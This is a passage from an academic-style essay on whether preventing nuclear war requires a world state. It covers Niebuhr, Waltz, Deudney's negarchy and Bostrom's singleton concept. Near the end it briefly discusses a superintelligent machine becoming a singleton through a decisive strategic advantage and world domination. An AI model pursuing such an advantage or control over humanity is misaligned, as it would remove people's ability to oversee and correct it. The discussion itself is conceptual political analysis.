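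If the risk of nuclear war were a constant 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would be 45 percent, so the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is quite compatible with that risk. It is stronger evidence against an annual risk of 3 percent, which would leave only a 9 percent chance. Rendall makes a similar point about great-power war. Such wars have averaged about two per century in modern times, and at that rate an eighty-year gap would occur by chance about one time in five.

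Optimists think the risk has been far lower. Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz, quoted in Mueller's *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, called the probability of war between America and Russia "practically nil" because both sides feared escalation. Mueller also thought such a war very unlikely, but he believed the memory of the Second World War would have deterred both superpowers even without nuclear weapons. If attitudes to war are changing permanently, the yearly risk could keep falling even without a world government. Craig replies that people who now see nuclear weapons as barbaric could change their minds.

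The risk has risen and fallen over time. Hellman assumes a constant rate only for simplicity, and estimates that the worst month of 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, probably contained over a tenth of all the risk in 66 years. Relations improved greatly in the late 1980s, when Washington and Moscow agreed to eliminate whole categories of weapons. But Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025), in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, found that governments had since undone much of this progress. By March 2025 the United States and Russia had broken, left or suspended all but one of their arms control agreements, and China was expanding its arsenal at an unprecedented rate. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) called an intense conventional war between two nuclear-armed states a realistic possibility. Lewis-Jones cites a war game in which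 three of fifteen simulated conflicts over Taiwan ended in a strategic nuclear exchange, though this result doesn't show how likely such a conflict is.

None of this looks like a risk that halves every decade. If it did, the risk in the tenth decade would be about one in 50,000 a year, and no one has shown that rivals who threaten each other with nuclear weapons can be that safe. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* points out that deterrence depends on the risk that a conflict might become nuclear. If that risk disappeared while the weapons remained, leaders would have less reason to avoid the smaller wars that can escalate. This suggests that the risk cannot fall below some minimum while peace rests on nuclear threats, and in that case Craig and Rendall are right about the long run. But plausible values for that minimum differ by a factor of ten or more, so we cannot tell from the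 evidence whether humanity has decades or many centuries to find something better.

By the same arithmetic, a world state with a constant yearly chance of breaking up in a nuclear civil war would be certain to do so eventually. Its advocates therefore need to show that the yearly risk would be much lower than under anarchy, or would keep falling.

### Why a world state may be impossible to build

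Niebuhr gave the classic objection in "The Illusion of World Government" (1949). He argued that only tyrants create governments by decree, and that governments have limited power to hold a community together. People obey laws mainly because they share a rough idea of justice with those who make them, so a police force depends on a community that already exists. Niebuhr told federalists who cited the American founders that the founders were perfecting a union the colonies had already formed in a common war against Britain. He knew of no peoples who had formed a community because they feared one another, although fear of a common enemy had often united peoples.

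That last observation is a particular problem for nuclear one-worldism, which relies on mutual fear to bring states together. Niebuhr overstates the general rule, because many governments came before the communities they now rule. French kings governed Bretons and Provençals long before most of them thought of themselves as French. But conquest or dynastic marriage usually brought such peoples under one ruler, and neither would work on a modern nuclear power.

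He had raised a more practical difficulty in a wartime essay that Providence (2017) reprinted. He complained that idealists imagined a central pool of power without asking where the power would come from. An international authority starts with no armies or taxpayers of its own. It has to get them from the strongest states, which need its protection least and have the most to lose by strengthening it.

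Morgenthau objected that states compete in arms because they compete for power, so they would have to settle their political conflict before they could disarm. In 1959 he predicted that the outcome of the Cold War would depend on "performance", meaning which system proved better able to satisfy basic human aspirations, rather than on negotiation. He could see only two shortcuts to a single authority. The United States could disarm and leave the world to the Soviet Union, or the West could conquer the Soviet Union. He thought both were unacceptable, so the only course left was to muddle through.

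The Cold War ended much as he had predicted, and its aftermath is the closest thing to a test of his precondition. Large cuts in nuclear arsenals came quickly, but no government proposed to hand its remaining weapons to a common authority. Rendall notes that the United States rejected even a much milder reform of the international order. A political settlement may therefore be necessary for a world state but far from sufficient. Perkovich and colleagues also doubt that politics must always come first. They think better relations lead to arms cuts, which in turn improve relations, so governments can begin with either.

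Waltz, the most influential realist of the next generation, thought world government was a logical but unattainable remedy for war. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he added that pursuing it would be dangerous. A central agency must be stronger than the states it protects, and the more powerful and frightened those states are, the stronger it must be. But the stronger it becomes, the more each state has to gain by controlling it, or to lose if a rival does. The prospect of world government would therefore be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him the related worry that resistance to an oppressive world government could cause endless civil wars. Waltz also did not think that sharing a government made people safe. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China may have killed 20 million people, far more than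 any war between states in the century after Napoleon.

A monopoly of nuclear weapons would limit such a war only if no faction captured part of the stockpile. The federalists' safeguards, such as capping each country's share of the force, make a mutiny along national lines harder, but they do not protect against a commander or a political party with followers in many countries. Waltz's argument is strongest before the new authority is secure, when every great power can still fight over who will run it.

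This period creates the transition problem. States cannot safely disarm until a protector exists, but the protector cannot be stronger than they are until they disarm. If the states disarm first, any state that cheats can dominate the rest. If the authority arms first, it becomes one more nuclear power, with officers and scientists from countries that distrust one another. Gradual transfer is more promising, because each state can stop if the others do, but the danger grows toward the end. Twenty hidden warheads would add only 1% to an arsenal of 2,000 but would triple an arsenal of ten. A government would therefore most want certainty at the last step before the authority takes over.

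The transition to a world state could also cause the war it was meant to prevent. Suppose the attempt carried a 25 percent chance of nuclear war and a completed world state would be perfectly safe. If the risk of war without the attempt stayed at 1 percent a year, the attempt would reduce the total chance of war over any period longer than about 29 years. If that risk started at 1 percent a year and halved every decade, the attempt would never reduce the total chance of war, which would be only 18 percent without it. People who accept the same long-run argument can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to try.

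### Realists as gradual reformers

Craig thinks critics are too quick to dismiss a world state as impractical. He notes that states grew out of warring groups with different cultures and beliefs, and that anyone who had predicted a union of France and Germany seventy years earlier, or a peaceful end to the Cold War forty years earlier, would have sounded foolish. These examples show that experts are poor judges of what is politically possible. They are less useful for working out how to create a world state, because the European Union never took over its members' armies and the Cold War ended without the two sides merging.

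William Scheuerman, a political theorist, answers the objection differently in *The Realist Case for Global Reform* (2011). He argues that later scholars misread the mid-century realists as defenders of the system of sovereign states. On his account, Morgenthau, Niebuhr, Herz and several others were "progressive realists" who wanted a postnational order but attacked the federalists for trying to found a government before there was a society to support it. Kielm also places Frederick Schuman and Georg Schwarzenberger in this group. Schuman thought only a world federation could end violence between states. Schwarzenberger set conditions for a federation, including legitimacy in the eyes of its citizens, and judged that an Atlantic union of democracies could meet them but the whole world could not.

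If Scheuerman is right, the writers who called world government infeasible were advising where to begin. Morgenthau hoped that international agencies doing useful work in areas such as health and trade would slowly give people a reason to be loyal to something larger than the nation. On this reading, world government is impossible until a world community exists, and governments can help create one. Scheuerman convincingly explains what these writers wanted. He does less to show that their method would work, since people can value an international health agency for decades without wanting to give it their army.

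Gradual reform also takes time, which puts it in conflict with the argument for a world state. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one during a century spent building a world community is only 37 percent. The gradual route is a good bet only if states can make anarchy much safer in the meantime, which the reformers who reject a world state also believe is possible. Herz recognized this when he put his holding operation first.

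### If a world state is both necessary and unattainable

Taken literally, the two claims are that only a world state can prevent nuclear war in the long run and that nobody can ever build one. Together they imply that nuclear war will come unless something else destroys humanity first. This conclusion is bleak, but that is no reason to think either claim is false.

The two claims usually concern different periods, however: a world state is said to be necessary over centuries and unattainable over the next few decades. Both can be true and the world can still survive long enough for conditions to change. Rendall doubts that "unattainable" is the right word. He thinks an international government with enough power could enforce nuclear disarmament, but that states value their sovereignty more. They have some reason to delay, because the benefits of deterrence are immediate while most of its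 expected harm falls on later generations. If the yearly risk of nuclear war is 1 percent, a leader who expects five years in office faces about a 5 percent chance of war in that time, but certain political damage from giving up the nation's weapons. Perkovich and colleagues report that leaders of nuclear-armed states believe unilateral disarmament would destroy them politically.

Delaying war still has value. Halving a constant annual risk of 1 percent would leave war eventually certain, but it would double the time before the cumulative chance of war reaches one half, from 69 years to about 139. Rendall therefore recommends research on how to make peace last until politics or technology changes, and forms of deterrence that would do less damage to the climate if they failed.

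The next best thing to a world state, though, may not be the arrangement that most resembles one. If Craig is right about the danger of a world government without a monopoly of force, a half-built world state might be worse than none. A government that accepted the whole realist argument could still have good reason to spend its effort on preventing the next crisis.

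## Deudney's alternative: mutual restraint without a world state

Deudney agrees with Craig and Morgenthau that nuclear weapons have made anarchy too dangerous, but he thinks states could restrain one another firmly enough to end anarchy without creating a ruler above them. If he is right, the argument from dangerous technology shows that the world needs some kind of government, but not that it needs a world state.

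### Violence interdependence

Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007) draws this idea from republican political thought, the tradition of writing about how people can govern themselves without a master. Its main claim is that security means avoiding both anarchy and hierarchy, because people have to fear their neighbors under anarchy and their ruler under an unchecked hierarchy. Deudney cites John Locke, who thought it much worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others than of 100,000 separate men.

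How much government people need depends on how much serious harm they can do one another, which Deudney calls violence interdependence. As Inoguchi explains in a 2008 review of *Bounding Power*, the restraints on violence can be physical or political. A mountain range or a lack of advanced weapons can keep two peoples safe from each other without any institutions. As weapons gain reach and power, these physical restraints stop working, and political ones have to replace them over the whole area the weapons can cover.

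Deudney distinguishes anarchy among individuals who live side by side, which has always been intolerable, from anarchy among states, which was usually bearable, at least before industrial warfare, as Reilly explains in a 2007 review reposted in *The Long View* (2020). In Craig's summary of the rest of the account, states grew as weapons improved, until the Second World War overwhelmed European-sized countries and left two continent-sized ones dominant. Nuclear missiles have made even a continent too small to protect its people, so the area that needs a government is now the whole planet.

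Deudney's theory is more convincing as an account of what government people need than of what government they get. Reilly points out that geography has not reliably determined the size of governments. Mountains divide the Andes as thoroughly as they divide Greece, yet by the sixteenth century the Andes had one of the most centralized empires in history. Europe went through two world wars without acquiring the common government that the theory suggests it needed.

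Deudney thinks that nuclear weapons make it necessary to leave anarchy but have also closed the usual routes to a larger state. In an interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), he explained that states used to form when one group subdued the others, or when several groups united against an outside threat. Today the great powers can destroy one another far more easily than conquer one another, and humanity has no outside enemy.

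### The Philadelphian system

Deudney's way around this obstacle is negarchy, an arrangement in which each part can stop the others from doing certain things but none can command the rest. The name refers to negative power, which the American senator John C. Calhoun described as the power "of preventing or arresting action".

Deudney's model is the American union from 1787 to 1861, which he calls the Philadelphian system after the city where delegates wrote the Constitution. *The Philadelphian system* (1995) argues that this union was neither a state nor a system of independent states. It had no monopoly of legitimate violence, since the member states kept their own militias. Each member also had an equal vote in the Senate, which James Madison described as a recognition of the sovereignty they still held. In the 1830s Alexis de Tocqueville saw "twenty-four small sovereign nations", and until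 the Civil War people generally wrote "the United States are" rather than "is". But the members had too little autonomy to count as independent countries.

The example shows that an order between anarchy and a state can exist and govern a large territory. It is less encouraging about how such an order begins and ends. Deudney grants that the union depended partly on the conditions of its time and place. One was fear of European powers, which has no planetary equivalent. Morgenthau objected that the founding was an event in the history of a single nation, and so a poor guide for nations that distrust one another.

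The union ended in a civil war that killed about 700,000 people. One breakdown in 74 years is no better than the annual risk of about 1 percent that several researchers estimate for nuclear war under anarchy, although a single case proves little. The system of mutual vetoes was also morally flawed, because it protected slavery for as long as it kept the peace. Any order built on vetoes will tend to preserve whatever its members were doing when they joined.

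### Government without foreign enemies

Deudney expects a world union to need less central power than the American one had. Many features that make states dangerous to their own people exist because states have to fight each other. The delegates at Philadelphia considered having two executives, as the Roman republic had two consuls, but settled on a single commander-in-chief because they thought an army in the field needed one. A world government would have no foreign wars to fight, so it could do without a strong executive and take its time to reach agreement. Deudney credits the novelist H. G. Wells with an early version of the idea that a world government would not look like an enlarged nation-state.

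Deudney recognizes that his argument may not hold if humans expand into space. If people settled other planets, people on Earth would have rivals again and would have to unite under a much more hierarchical government to defend themselves. A single state that controlled the space around Earth with weapons could also come to rule the world in practice, whatever its legal status. Deudney opposes large-scale expansion into space partly for these reasons.

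Reilly thinks a world government would still face external threats even if humanity stayed on Earth, because nature can threaten a society as an enemy does. Some historians believe that the earliest despotisms arose to manage rivers, and people worried about global warming sometimes imagine similar powers over the whole planet. This is a fair warning about a world government with many tasks, but it applies less to Deudney's proposal, which would cover only weapons and the places from which states might use them.

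A government also needs force against its own members, and here the case for a weak center is harder to make. *Bounding Power* argues that a central monopoly of force is unnecessary because modern populations are very hard to conquer and the members could rebuild their nuclear weapons if one of them cheated. Reilly replies that if nobody can conquer a region, nobody can govern it either. A union that regulated only nuclear sites would not have to govern whole regions, but it would still have to get its inspectors into those sites. And if a nuclear power refused to join, or joined and later left, the union would have the kind of outside enemy that Deudney's argument assumes does not exist.

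### The egg carton

If nuclear weapons have turned states from hard billiard balls into fragile eggs, merging them into a world state would be an attempt to make a bigger billiard ball. Deudney instead wants an egg carton, a structure that keeps each state intact and stops it from hitting the others. The image explains his aim well but is less helpful about enforcement, because states, unlike eggs, may try to escape their restraints.

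He calls the program "whole earth security", after a book he published in 1983, and describes his general position as republican-federal nuclear one-worldism. The union would ban everyone, including itself, from having deployed nuclear weapons, and its international bodies would have only minimal force. It would also neutralize areas outside national territory from which states could strike each other, such as orbital space. Since its rules would bind all its members, it would be a world government in the broad sense, though not a world state.

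Control would begin with fissile material. States would draw up a complete world inventory, stop making plutonium and enrich less uranium. They could then either entrust the remaining material to a global military guardian or dispose of it by burning it in reactors or burying it. Deudney expects nuclear states to resist both options, so he prefers the recessed deterrent, in which the sites for rebuilding weapons would be alike in every member state.

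A second layer of restraint would apply to research. States would publish the results of their weapons tests or, better, carry out tests only together. The Antarctic Treaty combines disarmament with open science and lets inspectors visit at short notice, and Deudney would extend this approach to weapons laboratories through Bohr's "open labs". He admits that this is radical by present standards. It would also expose what rivals most want to hide, so a state that expected to lead in a new technology would have the strongest reason to refuse.

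Once weapons take longer to prepare, more people have time to take part in a decision to use them. Today one leader can often decide alone. Deudney would instead require the agreement of several "concurrent authorities". *Bounding Power* included a stronger version, in which a global agency would hold part of the launch codes and release that part only when agreed criteria had been met. States would also make matching changes to their own constitutions, so that each government faced restraints at home similar to those on its rivals, without a common enforcer.

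Deudney would make leaders and officials who broke the rules personally liable under criminal law. He would partly remove the immunity that protects heads of state, set uniform standards of policing, and create courts with universal jurisdiction over violations. Punishing the people responsible is in principle much better than bombing or starving their country. But someone would have to arrest them, and a president who had secretly assembled a dozen warheads would probably also control the police.

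Deudney also proposes education and ceremonies, because people easily forget dangers they never see. Schools in all member states would teach the effects of nuclear war, and leaders would meet periodically to swear allegiance to the union's constitution. He even suggests occasionally detonating a nuclear weapon in a remote place, with the officials responsible for such weapons sitting as close as safety allowed. These measures restrain nuclear powers less than the rest of the program does, but they are the easiest to start. Countries that have already renounced nuclear weapons could begin them now and press the nuclear powers to join.

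Finally, the union would be confederal, with an explicit right to withdraw. This suits Deudney's aim of avoiding hierarchy, and it would settle in advance whether members may secede, the question over which the American union went to war. The union could require a member that wanted to leave and rearm to give long notice and accept continued inspection, which would at least warn the others. But it could not force a great power to stay without becoming the kind of authority Deudney wants to avoid.

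### Does negarchy depend on political culture?

Reilly's most important objection is to the constitutional part of this design. Deudney believes that procedures can hold a modern republic together even if its citizens are not unusually virtuous. Reilly answers that procedures work only where officials are reasonably honest and public-spirited, and that "the world is full of failed states with splendid constitutions." He adds that the ultimate check on power in a republic is the sovereignty of its people, and that institutions above the state lack this almost entirely.

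The objection matters a good deal for concurrent authorities. Suppose three officials have to approve any use of nuclear weapons. This may be a real restraint in a country with independent courts and a strong legislature, but it is probably a formality where one man appoints and dismisses all three. Because one reckless government can start a nuclear war, a system of parallel constitutions is only as safe as the weakest of them.

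Some parts of the design depend much less on culture. Inspectors can measure plutonium as well in a dictatorship as in a democracy, and dismantled weapons take time to reassemble under any government. Launch codes held abroad would also restrain an autocrat, at least until his engineers replaced the locks on the weapons. Deudney's proposal is therefore more credible where it relies on the physical state of the weapons than where it relies on law in countries that have never had independent courts.

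Inoguchi criticizes Deudney for building his theory almost entirely from a Western tradition, although many non-Western countries have their own histories of thinking about sovereignty and restraint. This does not make the theory false, but a union that needs Chinese and Indian consent would have a better chance if its supporters could defend it using Chinese and Indian ideas as well as those of the American founders.

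### Craig's criticism

Craig published his main criticism in 2019 in the same journal issue as *Going Critical*, where Deudney developed his proposal. In *The nuclear condition in the twenty-first century*, the issue's editors, Beardsworth, Behr and Luke (2019), presented Craig and Deudney as offering different political architectures for the same danger.

Craig argues that states will care more about who runs the regime than about the wording of the treaty, because those people will carry out the inspections, judge suspected violations and act on them. He credits Stalin with understanding this in 1946, when the American plan for atomic control was international in name but the United States would have directed it in practice.

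In Craig's view, only the United States has the resources and influence to set up the kind of order Deudney wants. He also thinks Deudney wants it to be liberal and American-led. In 2012 Deudney and the political scientist John Ikenberry proposed an American strategy and looked forward to the "worldwide triumph of the liberal vision". The Philadelphian system is also an American tradition. Craig concludes that negarchy would amount to a Pax Americana, a peace that the United States would impose and control.

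Russia and China would therefore refuse to join. A union without them would face nuclear-armed outsiders, so it would need weapons, a foreign policy and a chain of command, and the world would be much as it is today. Craig considers two ways to bring them in. The West could wait for them to become liberal, but that might never happen, and waiting makes little sense if the danger is urgent. Or the United States could seek enough nuclear superiority to force them to join, which might cause the war everyone wants to prevent and would produce an American world state if it succeeded.

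Craig thinks the union could not remain free of hierarchy even if every great power joined. A regime powerful enough to reliably find and stop a member with hidden warheads would effectively be a state.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that the United States would have to be in charge. Deudney's argument from violence interdependence applies to Chinese and Russian cities as much as to American ones, so it does not depend on the members being liberal. Inspection does not require a leading state either. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases, and neither side answered to the other or to a common authority.

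But Craig's point regains some force because Deudney's proposal requires changes to national constitutions. A rule that let other officials block the leader's decisions would be a modest reform in some democracies but close to regime change in China or Russia. If Deudney dropped this requirement and relied on physical controls alone, the union would be more acceptable, but it would place fewer restraints on the governments that most need them.

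### Deudney's case in *Going Critical*

In a draft of *Going Critical* that Craig quotes, Deudney argues that arms control, if completed, "produces an exit from interstate anarchy" without creating a world state. Anarchy would end because every state, even the strongest, would depend on the arms control regime for its security. Craig thinks the great powers plainly would not, at present, give up their own weapons and depend on a regime they did not control.

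According to Lewis-Jones, Deudney thinks that states of every ideology want to survive physically, and that they are "far more likely" to accept verified mutual cuts than to create a central body and give it decisive military power. This is a good answer to half of Craig's criticism. If Russia and China would reject shared inspections for fear of who might run them, they should be even less willing to hand all their warheads to a world state. A fear of nuclear war strong enough to produce the compromise that Craig's world state needs should also be strong enough to produce Deudney's union.

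The comparison shows only that mutual cuts are easier to begin. States might still refuse the last and most dangerous cuts. Inoguchi complained that *Bounding Power* left the route to world government unclear, and asked how anyone would persuade nuclear states to disarm. Deudney replies in effect that each step makes the next one easier. His best evidence comes from the late 1980s, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev adopted a version of nuclear one-worldism and found a willing partner in Ronald Reagan, who had long disliked nuclear weapons. Their agreements went further than most experts had thought possible.

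Craig notes that no powerful supranational body came out of this period, and that institutions constrain nuclear states no more now than they did sixty years ago. Deudney says arms control did not fail, but states failed to persist with it. This is true of several treaties the United States left while they were still useful. But in saying so he concedes a good deal, since a system of mutual restraint has to keep states committed when their relations get worse. *Going Critical* is not optimistic. By Lewis-Jones's account, Deudney expects traditional national security policies to prevail, though he thinks a sudden collapse of civilization remains a distinct possibility.

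If a member of Deudney's union were caught cheating, the others would respond by rebuilding their own weapons, so the final sanction would still be retaliation, only slower. The delay would give leaders time to reconsider, but it would also give a state with hidden warheads a longer monopoly. Craig is right that this falls short of a guarantee, but so would his world state. Neither writer estimates which arrangement would have the lower yearly risk of disaster.

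Lewis-Jones objects that neither Craig nor Deudney explains why leaders have not already acted if they understand that nuclear war threatens the survival of their own states. He argues that states value a stable identity as well as physical safety, and that deterrence has become part of how nuclear powers see themselves. NATO, for example, declares that it will remain a nuclear alliance for as long as nuclear weapons exist. This may be part of the explanation, but a simpler one accounts for much of the same inaction. Leaders who believe that deterrence works can reasonably prefer it to an untested union, even if they know that it might one day fail.

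Lewis-Jones also suggests that deep arms control might be enough if it made arsenals too small to cause a severe nuclear winter, the global cooling caused by smoke from burning cities blocking the sun. This is a much easier target than zero, because a few hidden warheads would matter less if rivals kept a hundred each, and states could pursue it without settling who governs the world. But they could still kill many millions of people, and only their continued agreement would stop them from rebuilding the larger arsenals.

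## The singleton: Bostrom's wider concept of a single authority

A union like Deudney's might keep every great power from building a forbidden weapon, even though it would have no ruler. Whether the world would have a single authority under such a union depends on how broadly one defines the term, and Bostrom defines it very broadly.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrows the set theory term for a set with exactly one member and uses it for any world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. This agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It could also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

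By "any threat", Bostrom probably means any threat from rivals or rebels, as he can hardly mean every possible threat. In the blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), Technically Exists defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, and doubts that a singleton could be safe from everything. A large enough asteroid could destroy a world government that had no rival on Earth, but that government would still have been the only authority there. Rivals can also come from beyond Earth, and Bostrom writes that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach.

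### From a world republic to a moral code

Two of Bostrom's examples of a singleton, a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship, are familiar kinds of government. A singleton can contain many independent people and groups with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives may decide what it does.

A superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than any human, would also be a singleton if nobody could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So would a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it could dominate the world. Bostrom points out that such a machine might do little more than enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, so discreetly that people hardly noticed it in daily life. It would still be a singleton because of what it could do if challenged.

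Bostrom's broad sense of "agency" also covers a case with no organization. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, he would count those values, together with everyone who held them, as an agency. This stretches the word far beyond its usual meaning. Shared values remove most of the motive for cheating, but people who hold them can still get in each other's way, so somebody has to settle who does what.

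Bostrom's last example is a moral code that enforces itself. The code might tell its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough agents follow it, outsiders gain by joining, and it may spread to everyone. He gives no model of this, but a simple one shows what "enough" depends on. Suppose a share *x* of all agents follow the code. Their preferential treatment is worth *xb* to each follower, following the code costs *c*, and an outsider passes as a follower with probability *e*. A follower then gets *xb* − *c* and an outsider gets *exb*, so following pays if

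*x* > *c* / [*b*(1 − *e*)].

With *b* at 10, *c* at 3 and no outsiders passing as followers, self-interest is enough to spread the code once 30 percent of agents follow it. If outsiders pass as followers half the time, the threshold rises to 60 percent. If they pass more than 70 percent of the time, the code is never worth following for its benefits alone. A great power that needs little from others has a small *b*, so it might refuse to join even after everyone else had.

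Bostrom adds that the code would have to be prescriptive enough to make world society as a whole act in a coordinated, goal-oriented way. This reflects what he calls the one essential property of every singleton, the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each has some reason not to. A dictatorship that ruled the world securely would have this ability along with supremacy and control of its territory. Less familiar arrangements can have some of these features without the others.

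### Cases at the boundary

A federation whose only power was to hold all the world's nuclear weapons, much as the minimal federalists wanted, would probably count as a singleton. Although it would leave its members in control of major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory, it could probably take that control because it would have a monopoly on decisive force. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom allows that a singleton might strictly confine itself to enforcing rules laid down in a treaty. A federation that could only inspect laboratories would not count, because any large member could expel the inspectors.

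It is less clear whether a singleton's power itself could be narrow. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that a singleton could be a specialist, able to counter abrupt changes in evolution and nothing else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that he was not even sure what this would mean. A body that can stop everyone on Earth from doing one profitable thing must usually be able to overpower the strongest of them, and it could use that ability for other purposes.

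Two superpowers that always agree are harder to classify. If they agree because they want the same things, and nobody else can challenge them, they resemble Bostrom's example of shared values. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on singletons, writes that humanity would have to behave roughly like a coherent agent, and these two powers might achieve that together. But if they have different aims and agree only because it has suited both so far, either can end the arrangement, so together they cannot prevent an internal threat to their supremacy. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed for decades that other countries should not acquire nuclear weapons, but they were plainly not one agency. Since Bostrom's definition concerns what an agency is able to do, an unbroken record of agreement is not enough. He does not explain how firm the agreement would have to be.

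A treaty that no party can gain by breaking works much like the moral code, and a comprehensive one would presumably count as a singleton. Bostrom's examples of singletons in *Superintelligence* include a strong set of global norms with effective provisions for their own enforcement. A treaty that banned one weapon and left states to compete over everything else is a more doubtful case. It might solve that one problem completely, but it would not coordinate world society in general. It would also lack an obvious decision-maker, so the parties would have to negotiate again if a new danger appeared outside its terms.

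A hegemon (a single state strong enough to impose rules on all the others) might intervene only in emergencies. Bostrom discusses something close to this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper on technologies that civilization could not survive without much stronger policing and global governance. In theory, he writes, it would suffice if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone in a dire emergency. He adds in a note that if one actor had such power, a weak or latent form of global governance would presumably already exist. By analogy with the discreet machine, this hegemon would be a singleton even while it did nothing.

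Yet Bostrom does not call it a singleton there, and an example in *Superintelligence* suggests a stricter standard. In that example, as retold in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the United States could in theory have used its nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949 to create a singleton. This implies that the monopoly alone did not make the United States one. The two passages are compatible if the required advantage is very large, because a state that could get its way only by winning a major war does not yet have effective control over anyone else.

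### The concept in *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a singleton by its ability to solve all major global coordination problems. His examples range from a democracy to an alien overlord, so the term covers more than the single ruling machine that readers of the book may picture. If anything, this definition is wider than his 2005 one, because it does not require control over taxation or territory.

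Most of the book's arguments, however, concern a narrower kind of singleton, in which one organization holds supreme force. The main route to one begins with a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A project with such a lead could suppress its competitors. In Bostrom's example, the United States could have created such a singleton by threatening a nuclear first strike and carrying it out if necessary. It could also have taken a milder course and bargained for a strong international government, a United Nations with a nuclear monopoly and no veto.

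Bostrom uses the same narrower sense when he asks how capable a civilization must be to take over much of the accessible universe. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a later post for the reading group, "singleton" there means a civilization that is internally coordinated and has no opponents. Wary rivals who kept a treaty would hardly fit this description. But Bostrom does not restrict the term to conquest. According to Productivity Readers' summary of *Superintelligence* (2020), he returns to the subject in chapter 11, where he supposes that several superintelligent systems already exist. He thinks one of them might still gain a decisive lead in a second technological transition, and he also considers unification by treaty.

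### When the necessity claim is nearly true by definition

When several states have strong reasons to build a weapon that all of them would be better off without, restraint is a global coordination problem. If a singleton is any arrangement that reliably solves such problems, then the claim that restraint requires a singleton means only that solving them reliably requires something that reliably solves them. Someone could accept that and still not know what kind of arrangement would work.

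The claim that stopping dangerous technology requires a singleton in this wide sense still has some content, because it could be false. Such a singleton can solve all the major coordination problems, and a ban on one weapon might succeed with less than that. States may also hold back without any coordination because they see no use for the weapon. But even if the claim is true, it does not show that states need a common government, army or even office. Deudney's union might be enough, and so might a very firm understanding among the great powers.

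If a singleton is one organization with supreme force, the claim that stopping dangerous technology requires a singleton is substantive. It depends on the premises about promises and enforcement in the argument from dangerous technology, and events could count against it. If rival powers with separate armies kept a treaty against some tempting weapon for two centuries, that would be a serious problem for the claim. Someone using the broad definition, however, could reply that the treaty was itself a singleton.

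The argument's last premise is that the necessary power must be a world government or a singleton. If "singleton" covers everything that works, this premise is very likely true, but the argument then gives no reason to want a world government. The premise makes it easy to establish the claim in this broad sense and then mistakenly conclude that the world needs a supreme organization.

Bostrom mostly avoids the mistake himself. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he finds a reason to favor global governance capable of decisive action, but does not judge whether it outweighs the objections. He also leaves open whether such governance would rest on "unilateral hegemonic strength or powerful multilateral institutions". He treats anarchy as a matter of degree, which allows for many arrangements between today's world and a world state. The broad definition suits his purpose in 2005, which was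 to compare the long-run prospects of intelligent species that can solve their global coordination problems with those of species that cannot. The form of their institutions hardly matters for that comparison.

### What a singleton would solve and what it would cost

Bostrom thinks a good type of singleton could solve several problems that "may be unsolvable" in a world with a large number of independent agencies at the top. One is arms races, which he notes are costly even without a war. Another is a race to colonize space, which would waste resources according to a model by the economist Robin Hanson. A singleton might also change which traits help their bearers multiply, redirecting evolutionary pressures that would otherwise lead to a dystopia.

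Bostrom also includes extreme inequality. One state or group might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. This is an odd argument for a singleton because, as he concedes, the group with the lead might become one. He argues that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly, but this supports only a particular singleton, created early.

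Bostrom's argument is about a world with "a large number" of independent groups, but usually only a few great powers can build the most advanced weapons. Five governments can watch and bargain with one another in ways that five thousand groups cannot. So even if Bostrom is right about that world, a few great powers may not need a singleton to stop an arms race.

Bostrom concedes that if a singleton went bad, a whole civilization would go bad with it, without some of the correctives that states have now. A country with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its rivals, lose people to emigration and pick up foreign inventions, while its reformers can point to more successful societies. He thinks a good singleton could preserve some of these correctives by maintaining different societies within itself. He also concedes that some singletons would add costly layers of bureaucracy. Trying to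 create a singleton by force could be dangerous where opponents have significant power, although he adds that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

Most of these drawbacks apply only to singletons that are organizations, such as a world government. A moral code that everyone follows could also be a singleton, and it would need no world bureaucracy, though a bad code could be as hard to escape as a bad government. An argument for a singleton is therefore not necessarily an argument for a world government.

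In a mailing-list discussion in August 1997, Bostrom wrote that people should be willing to accept great inefficiency for a world government if it reduced the risk of total annihilation. Forste (1997), in *Re: Hanson antiproliferation method?*, replied that most serious outbreaks of fighting were now civil wars, and he saw no reason to think a world government would be better at preventing annihilation in a civil war. Bostrom's later definition of a singleton excludes this problem, because an agency that can prevent every internal threat to its supremacy cannot lose a civil war, but it doesn't show how anyone could build such an agency. A world government that might break apart would not be a singleton in his sense, and nobody could count on it for the benefits he lists.

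## The vulnerable world hypothesis and what it implies for global governance

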